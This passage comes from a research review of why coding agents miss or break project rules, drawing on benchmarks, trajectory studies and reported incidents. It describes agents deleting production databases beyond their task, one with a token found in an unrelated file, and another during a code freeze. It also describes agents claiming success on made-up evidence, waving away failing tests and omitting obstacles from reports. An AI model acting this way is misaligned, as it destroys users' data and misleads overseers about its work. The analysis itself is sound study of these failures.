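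This result suggests that better searching alone may not solve the problem, but it probably understates how much the rules could help. An agent revising code that already works may change as little as possible, whereas one that had the rule at the start could have chosen a different design. Some of the remaining violations may also be mistakes by the judges, whose verdicts matched those of human experts on 80.8% of a sample of 318 patches. Some patches that the projects' own developers had accepted also broke the constraints, so zero violations was not a realistic target.

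### Rules in the context from the start

Two other benchmarks give the agent the rules before it begins. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 coding tasks, each with several rounds of requests and 25 to 35 rules. The rules are spread across five places: the system prompt, tool descriptions, skill descriptions, project files such as CLAUDE.md, and the user's request. Twelve models followed between 72.1% (StepFun 3.5) and 85.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the rules the researchers could score.

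Some of that compliance is coincidence, because an agent told to run the tests after an edit might have run them anyway. To account for this, the researchers ran tasks on nine models without the rule to see what they did by default, and labelled other rules by judgement. Scores on rules that oppose the default were 66.1–78.6%, and every model scored 3.6 to 7.4 points lower on these rules than overall.

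The exact percentages depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.2 helped decide about 87% of the verdicts, and when Claude Opus 4.7 rejudged a sample, the two models agreed on only 62.1% of 116 clear cases. The gap between rules in general and rules that oppose a default is more trustworthy because it also appears in verdicts from a script that used no language model, where it averages 13 points.

A separate pilot from April 2026 gave nine models two opposite rules in different places. The models followed rules in system prompts, project files and user requests about equally often, rules in tool descriptions less often, and rules in skill descriptions least often, though the order varied somewhat from model to model. So a model can have a rule from a skill's description in its context and still follow a contrary rule from elsewhere.

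*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, October 2026) puts all the rules in the task message. The benchmark has 358 tasks based on real GitHub issues, with 2,836 constraints such as "reproduce the bug before fixing it" or "only change files in this folder". The best of 19 combinations of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, met 70.1% of the individual constraints, and the worst met 32.4%. Claude Opus 4.8 met every requirement in 19.0% of tasks. Agents did best on rules about dependencies (72.4% on average) and worst on rules about what to report at the end (41.0%).

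The researchers also had a language model assign a cause to each of 20,726 failures by 14 of the combinations.

| Label | What it means | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Not perceived | The agent shows no sign of trying to comply | 38.2% |
| Deprioritised | It understood the rule but broke it for another goal, such as passing the tests | 21.9% |
| Partial compliance | It did only part of what the rule required | 14.5% |
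| Misunderstood | It tried to comply with a wrong reading of the rule | 13.3% |
| Scaffold interference | The scaffold cut off text, limited a tool or added a conflicting instruction | 6.9% |
| Capability limitation | It tried to comply but lacked the skill | 5.2% |

These agents were given the rule in the message that set the task, so the 38.2% doesn't show how many failures better searching could prevent. The label "not perceived" could apply to an agent that missed the rule, lost track of it halfway through or ignored it without comment. Zhu and colleagues call the labels descriptions of behaviour, not measured causes, because the labelling model saw only the constraint and the judge's reasoning.

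The label would also fit the agent in the ledger example, which never retrieved the rule. A label based on what an agent failed to do doesn't show whether the rule was missing from the context or was there and had no effect.

### Where the rule stands and how long the file is

Developers often suspect that a long rules file makes an agent more likely to miss the rule that matters. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested this in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule was to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, which no model ever wrote without being given the rule. A script could check for the comment exactly, so the experiment didn't depend on a language model's judgement.

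In the main experiment, compliance stayed between 60% and 68% whatever McMillan changed:

- With a file of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines, it was 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0%.
- With the rule at five positions from top to bottom of a 250-line file, it ranged from 61.8% to 67.7%.
- With one rules file, two or four, it ranged from 61.7% to 68.2%.
- With a second file that banned comments inside functions, it was 64.1%, against 63.7% without the ban.

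None of these differences was statistically detectable. Given the size of the experiment, position and extra files are each unlikely to have an effect of more than about six points, though smaller effects are possible.

The task mattered much more. Compliance was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell as a session went on. On average, the odds that a function carried the comment dropped by 5.6% with each additional function the agent wrote. For components of the analytics page, compliance was 98% among the first three functions, 66% among the fourth to fifteenth and 14% among the sixteenth to twenty-third. McMillan noticed this decline only while analysing the data, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline, so the size of the effect needs confirming.

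Still, missing information doesn't easily explain the pattern. An agent that writes the comment on its first three functions has evidently received the rule. If it omits the comment on the tenth, it has either lost track of the rule or stopped applying it.

Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026), in *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, found that a rule's position matters. They gave two models a specification for moving database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL and had them convert 31 pieces of code, three times each. They varied where the rule for writing string parameters appeared in the document on data types, but kept its wording the same.

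| Place of the rule | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Absent | 19% |
| In a paragraph at the end | 23% |
| In both the paragraph and the main table | 34% |
| In the main table of type conversions | 42% |

Nearly all of the effect came from one model, whose compliance rose from 38% without the rule to 78% with the rule in the table. The other model's compliance stayed between 3% and 6% wherever the rule was. The second result is as important as the first, because supplying the rule made almost no difference to that model's compliance.

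The researchers also repeated identical runs of a related measurement on 25 pieces of code. The difference between having the specification and not having it typically varied by 14.4 points from one repeat to the next. The measurement differs from compliance, but this variation is a reason for caution about the smaller gaps in compliance. The 19-point gap between putting the rule in the end paragraph and putting it in the table seems real, but the eight-point gap between the table alone and both places may not be. That gap is therefore weak evidence that repeating a rule makes it less effective.

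These results are compatible with McMillan's. McMillan moved a line up and down a list of instructions, while Grynets and colleagues moved a rule into the table where a model would look up the conversion it was about to make. Plausibly, a rule's distance from the top of a file matters little, and it helps to put the rule where the model looks when making the relevant decision. The evidence that this placement helps comes from only one rule and one responsive model.

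### When the rule is out of date or fits the task badly

Agents can also follow a rule too readily. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (October 2026), Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the rules file contradicted the existing code. For instance, the file required print() for reporting progress, while every module used logging. They asked Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol to add a feature, without mentioning conventions in the request.

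The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%, though they hadn't overlooked the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs, but in those runs it still followed the file in 86.2% of its choices. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

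The result reversed when the user's own instruction file included one sentence directing the agent to follow the existing code where code and documentation disagree, and to report each inconsistency. With that sentence, 91.4% of choices matched the code and every run passed its tests.

Xu and Wu think the cause is how the two sources reach the model. The scaffold presents a rules file as instructions, while code arrives as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give tool output less weight than instructions, so that a sentence hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The reversal is consistent with this explanation, though a clear instruction about which source to trust might work for other reasons.

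If they are right, this matters for rules in unusual places, such as the append-only comment in the old migration, which would also arrive as tool output. Suppose the project's AGENTS.md contained the instruction "fix wrong ledger amounts in place". An agent that had read both might well follow AGENTS.md and perhaps mention the comment in its report. In the original example, AGENTS.md had no instruction about this, so nothing there would have conflicted with the comment.

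Outdated instructions did less harm in tests on real projects. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 22 repair tasks, using three outdated instructions from active projects. The agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated procedure in about two-thirds, but they never went to an outdated code location, because none of those tasks required it. They still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but did not correct the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. An obsolete path causes an error that the agent can work around, but code that follows an obsolete convention still runs, so the agent gets no such error.

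Up-to-date rules can also do harm. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) gave four agents the same programming tasks with and without a 278-word rules file, and scored their work with tests the agents couldn't see. The file changed three agents' scores by less than 2.5 points. The fourth agent, Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 99.0% without the file and 67.7% with it.

Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. One was to add idempotency keys, labels that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice. The other was to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for these keys. Codex added them as a requirement and failed tests that didn't expect them, while the other three agents kept to the task. Codex scored 100% with a neutral file of the same length, so the file's length didn't cause the failures.

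Dhuri hadn't planned this conflict, and the tests reflect Dhuri's view that the task should take precedence. Someone who wanted idempotency keys everywhere would say only Codex complied. Still, the drop shows that giving an agent more rules can worsen its results even when it obeys them.

### How much of the problem retrieval can explain

A rough estimate is possible wherever researchers measured violations both with and without the rule. If v₀ is the violation rate of agents that don't have the rule and v₁ the rate of those that do, then the share of violations that supplying the rule removes is

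share removed = (v₀ − v₁) / v₀

The table applies this to the experiments that allow it, including the contribution policies of Yang and colleagues from the previous section. Their four agents disclosed AI use in 29% of unaided runs and in 77–97% of runs when they received the clause itself. The last row is from an earlier study by Mohammadi and colleagues, which Mehtiyev and colleagues summarise. Agents in that study chose the preferred way of writing code in 33% of decisions without a written standard and in 100% when a standard agreed with the existing code.

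| Rule | Violations without it | Violations with it | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints from code review, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 35% | 12% |
| Constraints from code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 31% | 17% |
| String parameters, rule in the table, two models | 81% | 58% | 28% |
| String parameters, the more responsive model | 62% | 22% | 65% |
| The `// @tracked` comment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32–40% | 60–68% |
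| Disclosing the use of AI, four agents | 71% | 3–23% | 68–96% |
| Preferred way of writing code | 67% | 0% | 100% |

The estimates therefore range from about an eighth to all. Averaging them would be meaningless because the rows differ in ways that affect the result. Rules that require one fixed line or sentence are easy to apply once the agent has them, and they are mostly in the lower half of the table. The constraints from code review require judgement about design. They also arrived after the patch was finished, and fallible judges decided whether the agent had complied. If a judge wrongly marks a good patch as a violation, supplying the rule can't remove that violation, so the estimated share is too low.

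Giving an agent a rule can prevent few violations if the model already follows that rule in most cases. *Harness-IF* and *ANCHOR* can't be included in the table because neither measured violation rates for the same agents with the rules removed. With the rules present, agents broke 14–28% of the scored rules in *Harness-IF* and 30–68% in *ANCHOR*.

The formula also assumes that an agent without help never finds the rule. If agents already find it with probability f, and then do as well as agents that receive it, perfect retrieval would remove

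share removed = (1 − f)(v₀ − v₁) / ((1 − f)v₀ + f v₁)

Take a rule like the `// @tracked` comment, with v₀ at 100% and v₁ at 35%. If agents never find the rule, perfect retrieval removes 65% of violations. If they find it half the time, perfect retrieval lowers the violation rate from 67.5% to 35%, which removes 48% of violations. The same rule would therefore show a larger reduction in a file agents rarely open than in one they usually open.

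These experiments suggest that failure to retrieve the rule could explain around two-thirds of violations or more when the rule is short and explicit, and agents rarely come across it and wouldn't follow it by habit. For rules that need judgement about design, the only direct estimate is below a fifth, which is probably too low. The append-only comment looks like the first kind, since an agent that understood it would only have to write an INSERT instead of an UPDATE. But every experiment in the table gave the agent its rule as an instruction or a specification. None measured how often an agent obeys a rule it comes across by chance, as one line among hundreds in a tool's output, while looking for something else.

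## Recorded runs: how an early gap becomes a silent error

An experiment with one planted rule shows whether the agent kept that rule, but not how a mistake grows over the rest of the job, which requires reading whole trajectories. In *Failure as a Process* (July 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues annotated 1,794 trajectories, about 63,000 steps in all.

The runs covered 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks graded by tests at the end. Zhao and colleagues combined seven models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Devstral 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Coder 480B) with three scaffolds (mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and Terminus2). Of the 1,794 runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations for each failed run, and two people then read the run and decided the final labels.

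### Three marks in a failed run

The annotators marked three steps in each failed run:

| Mark | What it means | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that, in hindsight, determined the failure | 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the agent never got back on course | about 12 |
| First visible sign | The first error message or failed check that exposed the problem | about 16 |

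The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came in the first third. The agent usually had little time to recover. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, even though the median steps at which they occurred were five apart. In about 39% of failed runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

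Lock-in means only that this agent did not recover, and another agent in the same position might have. The median for the first visible sign excludes runs in which no sign appeared.

In one run, GPT-5 in Terminus2 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. At step 2, the agent ran a command meant to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent took that as success, but it was still in the folder /app. The search had probably found no repository, in which case the shell would have treated the empty result as the current folder and given no error.

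At step 6, the agent ran Git commands to show the current branch name and create a branch called main. Inside a repository, both commands normally print something, but again there was no output. The agent carried on, and the annotators marked this step as the point of lock-in. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page of the site in /app without an error. At step 23, it tried to add the files to Git, which returned the error "not a git repository".

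Running `pwd`, which prints the current folder, would have exposed the mistake at step 3. Until step 23, the only clue was missing output, and *AbsenceBench* found models much worse at spotting missing text than added text. The error became visible because the last part of the job needed a repository. In the ledger example, nothing the agent did after its UPDATE needed the old rows, so the first sign came five weeks after the run ended.

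### What caused the decisive errors

Zhao and colleagues assigned each decisive error one cause:

| Class | Cause | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | False premise | Acts on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| Epistemic | Specification neglect | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Epistemic | Output misreading | Misinterprets a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
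| Epistemic | Ignored signal | Continues despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| Epistemic | Premature action | Acts before basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence | Knowledge gap | Lacks knowledge of the field, tool or programming interface | 24.0% |
| Competence | Capability limitation | Picks a reasonable strategy but can't carry it out | 8.8% |
| Environment | Environment blocker | Something outside the agent prevents success | 8.8% |
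| Environment | Other | None of the above | 0.6% |

Epistemic errors, meaning those to do with knowledge, account for 57.9% of the decisive errors. They were the largest class for all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, with shares from 44% to 80%. Zhao and colleagues define them as cases where the agent already had access to the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. They conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse information than because they lack ability.

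But information can be available in the environment without being in the agent's context. An agent that neglects a stated requirement, misreads output or ignores a signal has received the relevant text, and those causes add up to 23.4%. False premises and premature actions add up to 34.4%, and many of those agents had never looked for the information they needed. The agent in /app, for example, had not seen the name of its current folder. More checking would help such an agent, but one that forgets a requirement needs a different fix.

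The paper's main example of a false premise shows that even the 34.4% is a mixture. Gemini 2.5 Pro in mini-SWE-agent had to create the folder /srv/shared and a user group. It used sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". It then ran `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research` and got the same message. It concluded from this that it had no permission to create the folder, and it built everything under its home folder instead.

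The message meant only that sudo wasn't installed. A shell runs the command after `&&` only if the one before it succeeded, so the second sudo error showed that the agent had just created /srv/shared. The agent had this evidence in its context but misread it. The 30.7% therefore doesn't measure the share of failures that better searching would prevent. Reading a manual, though, might have closed some of the knowledge gaps.

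### Watching for the error as it happens

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could detect these failures during the run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs, half of them failures, and judged whether each run was already past lock-in. It received either only the task's name or the name and main requirements.

With only the name, it detected 18.2% of the partial runs that were past lock-in. The requirements raised this to 28.8%. The table shows how the detection rate depended on the cause:

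| Cause of the failure | Task name only | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | 3% | 22% |
| Capability gap | 12% | 30% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Environment | 38% | 42% |

Environment problems show up in the agent's behaviour, for instance as repeated error messages, while a run that neglects a requirement looks healthy to anyone who doesn't know the requirement. The monitor rarely raised false alarms, but it detected fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in, so it mostly confirmed them after lock-in.

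In the ledger example, a monitor that had the developer's full request would still have detected nothing wrong, because the request didn't mention the append-only rule. Someone would have had to give the monitor the rule, and anyone who knew to do that could have given it to the agent instead.

### Reading before editing

If decisive errors come early, agents that read more before their first edit should do better. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found this pattern in 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. Agents that waited longer to make their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78).

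However, the agents that read first also tended to have better models. An agent with Claude 3 Opus edited immediately and solved 15% of the tasks, while one with Claude Opus 4.5 waited until about step 9 and solved nearly 80%, and much of that difference must come from the models. In six agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined more closely, the first edit came at about the same step whether the correct patch was small or large. These agents appear to follow a fixed pattern instead of adapting to how much information each task requires.

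The length of a run is a poor guide to whether it succeeded. Each of the 19 agents took 14% to 112% more steps on the tasks it failed than on those it solved, because agents take longer and fail more often on hard tasks. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents on the same task, the successful ones took slightly more steps, 44.0 on average against 39.6.

A long stretch of reading can also mean that the agent is lost. Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *What Resolve Rate Hides*, studied 2,500 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 on the same 500 bug reports. Stretches of at least ten searches or file reads without an edit or a test occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones. These stretches were also twice as common on the hardest tasks as on the easiest, so difficulty probably explains part of the difference.

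Finding the right file is often not enough. None of the 19 agents solved any of 12 bugs whose correct fixes each changed at most eight lines in one file. The best agent on each bug found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten.

One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution on high-resolution screens. Saving the figure stored the doubled number, so each save and reload doubled it again. The correct fix stores the original number. The agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it in four other files. This run would have received full marks on a benchmark that scores agents by the files they read.

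### Repairs that pass the tests

Every failed run in Zhao and colleagues' study failed a test, so a run that broke only untested rules would be among the 610 successes. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in security work.

The researchers gave seven agent systems 150 Python tasks that each required removing or avoiding a known type of security weakness. In 252 of the 1,030 usable runs, the code passed the functional checks but a security scanner or a risk score flagged it. After reading the code, the researchers confirmed 170 of these as silent failures, about 17% of the usable runs.

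In 82 of the 170, the agent left out a protection that the task required. In 52 it introduced a new vulnerability, often in a configuration file it had added. In the other 36 it wrote a protection that an attacker could get around. In one task, a program built a system command from a user's input, which let users slip in their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

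In 42 of the 82 omissions, the dangerous call was in the code the agent received, and the repair tasks named the vulnerability, so most of the omissions were not failures to find information. The closest match to the ledger is a group of 22 omissions in which the agent had to add a protection that nothing in the existing code suggested.

All the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the researchers chose some tasks to find more kinds of failure, so the 17% figure is not an estimate for current agents. Tests with harmless input can't reveal a missing protection, and that probably holds whichever model wrote the code.

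### How misses add up over a long task

Suppose an agent makes n decisions in a task and has a chance m of missing a relevant rule at each one. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

P(at least one miss) = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With m at 2%, the chance of at least one miss is 18% for ten decisions, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. An agent careful enough for short jobs can therefore miss something in most long ones.

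Violations are not independent when several decisions depend on the same rule. Suppose an agent changes the ledger 20 times in one session. If it looked for rules before each change, with a 2% chance of missing the append-only comment each time, it would have a 33% chance of at least one violation. If it looks once at the start and relies on the result, the chance is 2%, but a miss makes all 20 changes violate the rule. The expected number of violations is 0.4 in both cases.

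Independence also fails when later work builds on an earlier error. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, measured this in October with ten current agents. Each agent built 73 software features in two to ten stages, staying in one session and working from its own code throughout. It received the specification for one stage at a time, and nobody told it whether the previous stage had passed the hidden tests.

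| | First stage passed | Whole feature correct at the end | Stages after a failure in which the agent never noticed the earlier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.6% | 49.3% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.1% | 37.0% | 95.6% |
| All ten agents | 62.7% | 28.5% | 94.9% |

Agents got a stage's new behaviour right 70.2% of the time when they had passed the previous stage and 22.6% of the time when they had failed it. Part of the gap arises because some features are harder than others, but it hardly narrowed when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature (72.6% against 29.0%). Stronger agents are more likely to have passed the previous stage, which may explain some of the rest. In the trajectories themselves, 72.9% of failed later stages contained an error left over from an earlier one.

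Agents got the new behaviour right in about half of all stages. They passed the first stage 62.7% of the time and each later stage 70.1% of the time if they had not already failed one, which gives about a 22% chance of getting through four stages without a failure. If the stages were independent, the average failure rate would give about 6%. The formula, applied to that average, therefore overestimates how many runs contain an error. It also does not account for how failures cluster within a run: after failing one stage, a run failed 85.1% of the remaining stages on average.

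Task length alone did little harm in this experiment. Agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 67–78% of the time, and this rate did not decline in later stages. Long tasks are dangerous mainly because an agent that makes an early mistake builds more work on it.

### What summaries leave out and what tests repeat

There is little evidence on how often compaction, the summarising of a long conversation, loses a rule that the agent had read. In Wang and colleagues' data, stages in which the scaffold had summarised the context succeeded less often than other stages of similar length, by 6.2 percentage points among stages with fewer than 40 tool calls and 5.2 among those with 40 to 99. Harder stages may fill the context faster, which could explain the gap, and the comparison doesn't show what the summaries omitted.

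Another result suggests that agents do lose track of earlier text. Some stages failed because the agent's code lacked a name that the hidden tests needed, such as a function name. Of these missing names, 30.5% were in the specification for an earlier stage, but 44.1% were in the one for the current stage, so agents also overlook text they have just received.

A summary can also make an assumption look like a fact. After the tax correction, a summary might read "corrected 37 invoices by updating ledger_entries; all tests pass". If the developer then asked for a tool that corrects the tax on any invoice, the agent would have a precedent in its context for updating ledger_entries, but no sign that it had never checked whether such updates were allowed.

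The agent would probably also write a test for the new tool. If the test checks that the tax in the original ledger row has changed from 200.00 to 50.00, the tool can pass only by breaking the rule. A developer who later fixed the tool by replacing the UPDATE with a correcting row would see that test fail and might conclude that the fix was wrong.

Wang and colleagues found that agents' own tests are weak evidence that their code works. The agent's last test passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. When the agent's last test failed, the hidden-test pass rate was only slightly lower, at 45.2%. After a failed stage, a passing test was even weaker evidence, since only 24.5% of such stages passed the hidden tests.

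The researchers then examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests but still failed the hidden ones. The specification stated the expected behaviour outright in 34 of these stages and implied it in 12. In the other 14, the expected behaviour followed from the project's existing code. Those 14 most resemble the ledger example, because the agent could have learned what was expected only by looking beyond the request.

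### What the agent reports

Even when a sign of trouble appears, the agent may explain it away. In 367 stages of Wang and colleagues' experiment, the agent finished with a failing test of its own. In 321 of these, it said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before, but it had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23.

Zhao and colleagues found that 92% of successful runs responded to at least one error signal before it was too late, compared with 37% of failed runs. The comparison is partly circular, because a run that recovers from an error has usually responded to something. They also found that in 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence. The fabrication usually began at or after lock-in, so it hid failures more often than it caused them. In the ledger example, the error stayed hidden even though the agent's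 report was accurate.

Those models date from 2025, but incomplete reporting persists. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

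An agent that finds a file missing has identified a gap in its information. If it works around the gap without reporting it, the user is no better informed than if the agent had never noticed. The file might have contained a rule the agent needed, and a user who knew it was missing could supply the file or the rule.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for input on consequential decisions. This protects the user only if the model can tell which decisions are consequential. In the ledger example, the UPDATE was consequential because of a comment that the agent had not read.

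## Incidents and reports from deployed systems

Coding agents have deleted live data at several organisations, and some of the data's owners have published enough detail to identify which fact the agent lacked. These accounts show that the failure happens outside experiments and give an idea of the damage it can do. They can't be used to estimate how often it happens, because people report disasters more often than small mistakes and can't report errors they haven't noticed.

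The reports also contain little information about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that public data on incidents leave out sensitive material such as the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Most of the cases below rely on the owner's memory rather than the agent's trajectory.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

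Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes the night of 26 February 2026, when he was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform keeps a record of what it has created, called a state file, and without that file it behaves as if nothing exists yet. Claude had advised him to keep the new site separate from DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses, but he had put both in the same Terraform setup to save $5 to $10 a month.

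Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform started to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the old resources with the new ones. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the entire course platform.

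The agent had been removing the duplicates through AWS commands. It then said it would switch to `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The reasoning would have been right before the agent swapped the state file, but the new file listed the course platform's database, network and servers, so the command deleted them. Running `terraform state list` would have shown that they were in the file.

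Grigorev discovered the deletion when he opened the course platform and it was down. The database held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups were also deleted. AWS found a copy that he couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) traced the disaster to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` would have removed only the duplicates if the old state file had stayed on the old computer. Grigorev's account leaves unclear whether the agent printed the old file's contents, so the agent may never have read the relevant fact, or may have read it and failed to use it. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run Terraform commands. His own check failed because he was missing the same fact.

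### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms and kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of what happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it hit a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a storage disk at Railway.

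The agent needed an access token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to manage domain names and didn't know that the token could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway's server deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, which customers were using.

When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and it had not read Railway's documentation, which states that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The agent could have looked up both facts before acting.

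An explanation like this is weak evidence of why the model acted, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible story whether or not it is true. The trajectory would show what the agent had read, but Crane's post includes only the command and the explanation.

Crane first had to restore a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings, so he spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payments, calendars and e-mails. Railway later recovered all the data. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the agent had used an old route into the system that deleted volumes immediately. A user who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it.

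The agent might have avoided this deletion by reading more and finding the fact it was missing, or by following a rule it already had against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. The rule was about Git commands, but in its own explanation the agent treated it as covering the deletion.

Replit's agent provides a clearer example of the second kind. In July 2025 it wiped a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The user had told the agent about the freeze, so more searching would not have helped. Prisma, which makes database tools, cites the case as one of a series.

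### A table that seven others depended on

The closest match to the ledger example is in an undated entry of *SAM's Journal*. SAM is a product for managing coding agents, and its makers write the blog in the bot's voice. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the story. A vendor has little reason to invent a failure of its own product, though the entry also advertises the product's new safety checks.

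The agent had to add two columns to a table called projects in SQLite, a small database system. It followed a common recipe, which is to create a new table with the extra columns, copy the rows across, drop the old table and rename the new one. It had evidently read the table's definition. However, seven other tables, which held tasks, credentials, settings and other data, referred to projects with the instruction ON DELETE CASCADE. Under this instruction, when a row in projects is deleted, the database also deletes every row that depends on it. When the agent's script dropped the old table, the database emptied the other seven.

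The recipe includes a line that switches such links off first, and the agent had copied it. In ordinary SQLite that would have protected the data, but SAM runs on Cloudflare D1, a hosted version, where the line had no effect. The blog doesn't determine why. So the agent didn't know which tables depended on this one or whether its precaution worked on this system. The links were in the project's older migration files, like the append-only comment in the ledger example, but they were much easier to find. Every such link contains the words "REFERENCES projects", so one keyword search would have listed them all.

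The script produced no error, and the company's tools reported a successful deployment. Five AI reviewers had examined the change beforehand, and none objected. One wrote a "migration safety" section that covered column types, default values and the copying of rows, all of which are visible in the script, but didn't consider what other tables might refer to this one. Reviewers who start from the same script tend to miss the same things, so five of them provide much less assurance than five independent searches. Two copies of one model make a poor capture–recapture estimate for the same reason.

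The entry doesn't explain how anyone noticed the loss. The company restored the database to its state two minutes before the script ran. The agent could have avoided the loss without knowing about the seven tables, because SQLite can add a column with a single command that leaves the existing rows alone.

### Amazon's outdated wiki

Amazon's retail website had several outages within a week in March 2026. Amazon said in a public statement that one of them involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool found a relevant page, but the page didn't include the decisive fact, which was whatever had changed since it was written. Amazon's statement doesn't specify what had changed or what the tool advised.

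The rest of the story is in dispute. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that internal documents blamed Amazon's AI projects for the outages. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, those documents mentioned a trend of incidents tied to changes made with generative AI, and one outage blocked checkout, account access and prices for six hours. Amazon says that AI-written code caused none of the outages and that the wiki incident was a user error, which its systems allowed to spread too far. None of these sources connects the wiki advice to the six-hour outage, so the damage it did is unknown.

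By Amazon's account, though, better retrieval would have helped only if it had found something newer than the wiki page. The engineer also missed the mistake, perhaps because a tool's advice doesn't show how old its source page is.

### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

All of these cases became known because the damage was large. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary work instead. It uses logs that developers made public from 20,574 sessions with agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. The sessions come from 1,639 projects and date from September 2024 to April 2026.

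GPT-5.4 read each session and picked out episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or complained. A second pass threw out almost half because the quoted evidence didn't support them, which left 16,118. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. The model then labelled what had gone wrong. The agent violated a constraint in 38.3% of the episodes, misreported its own work in 22.6%, for instance by claiming that a broken feature was finished, and did things that nobody had requested in 10.2%.

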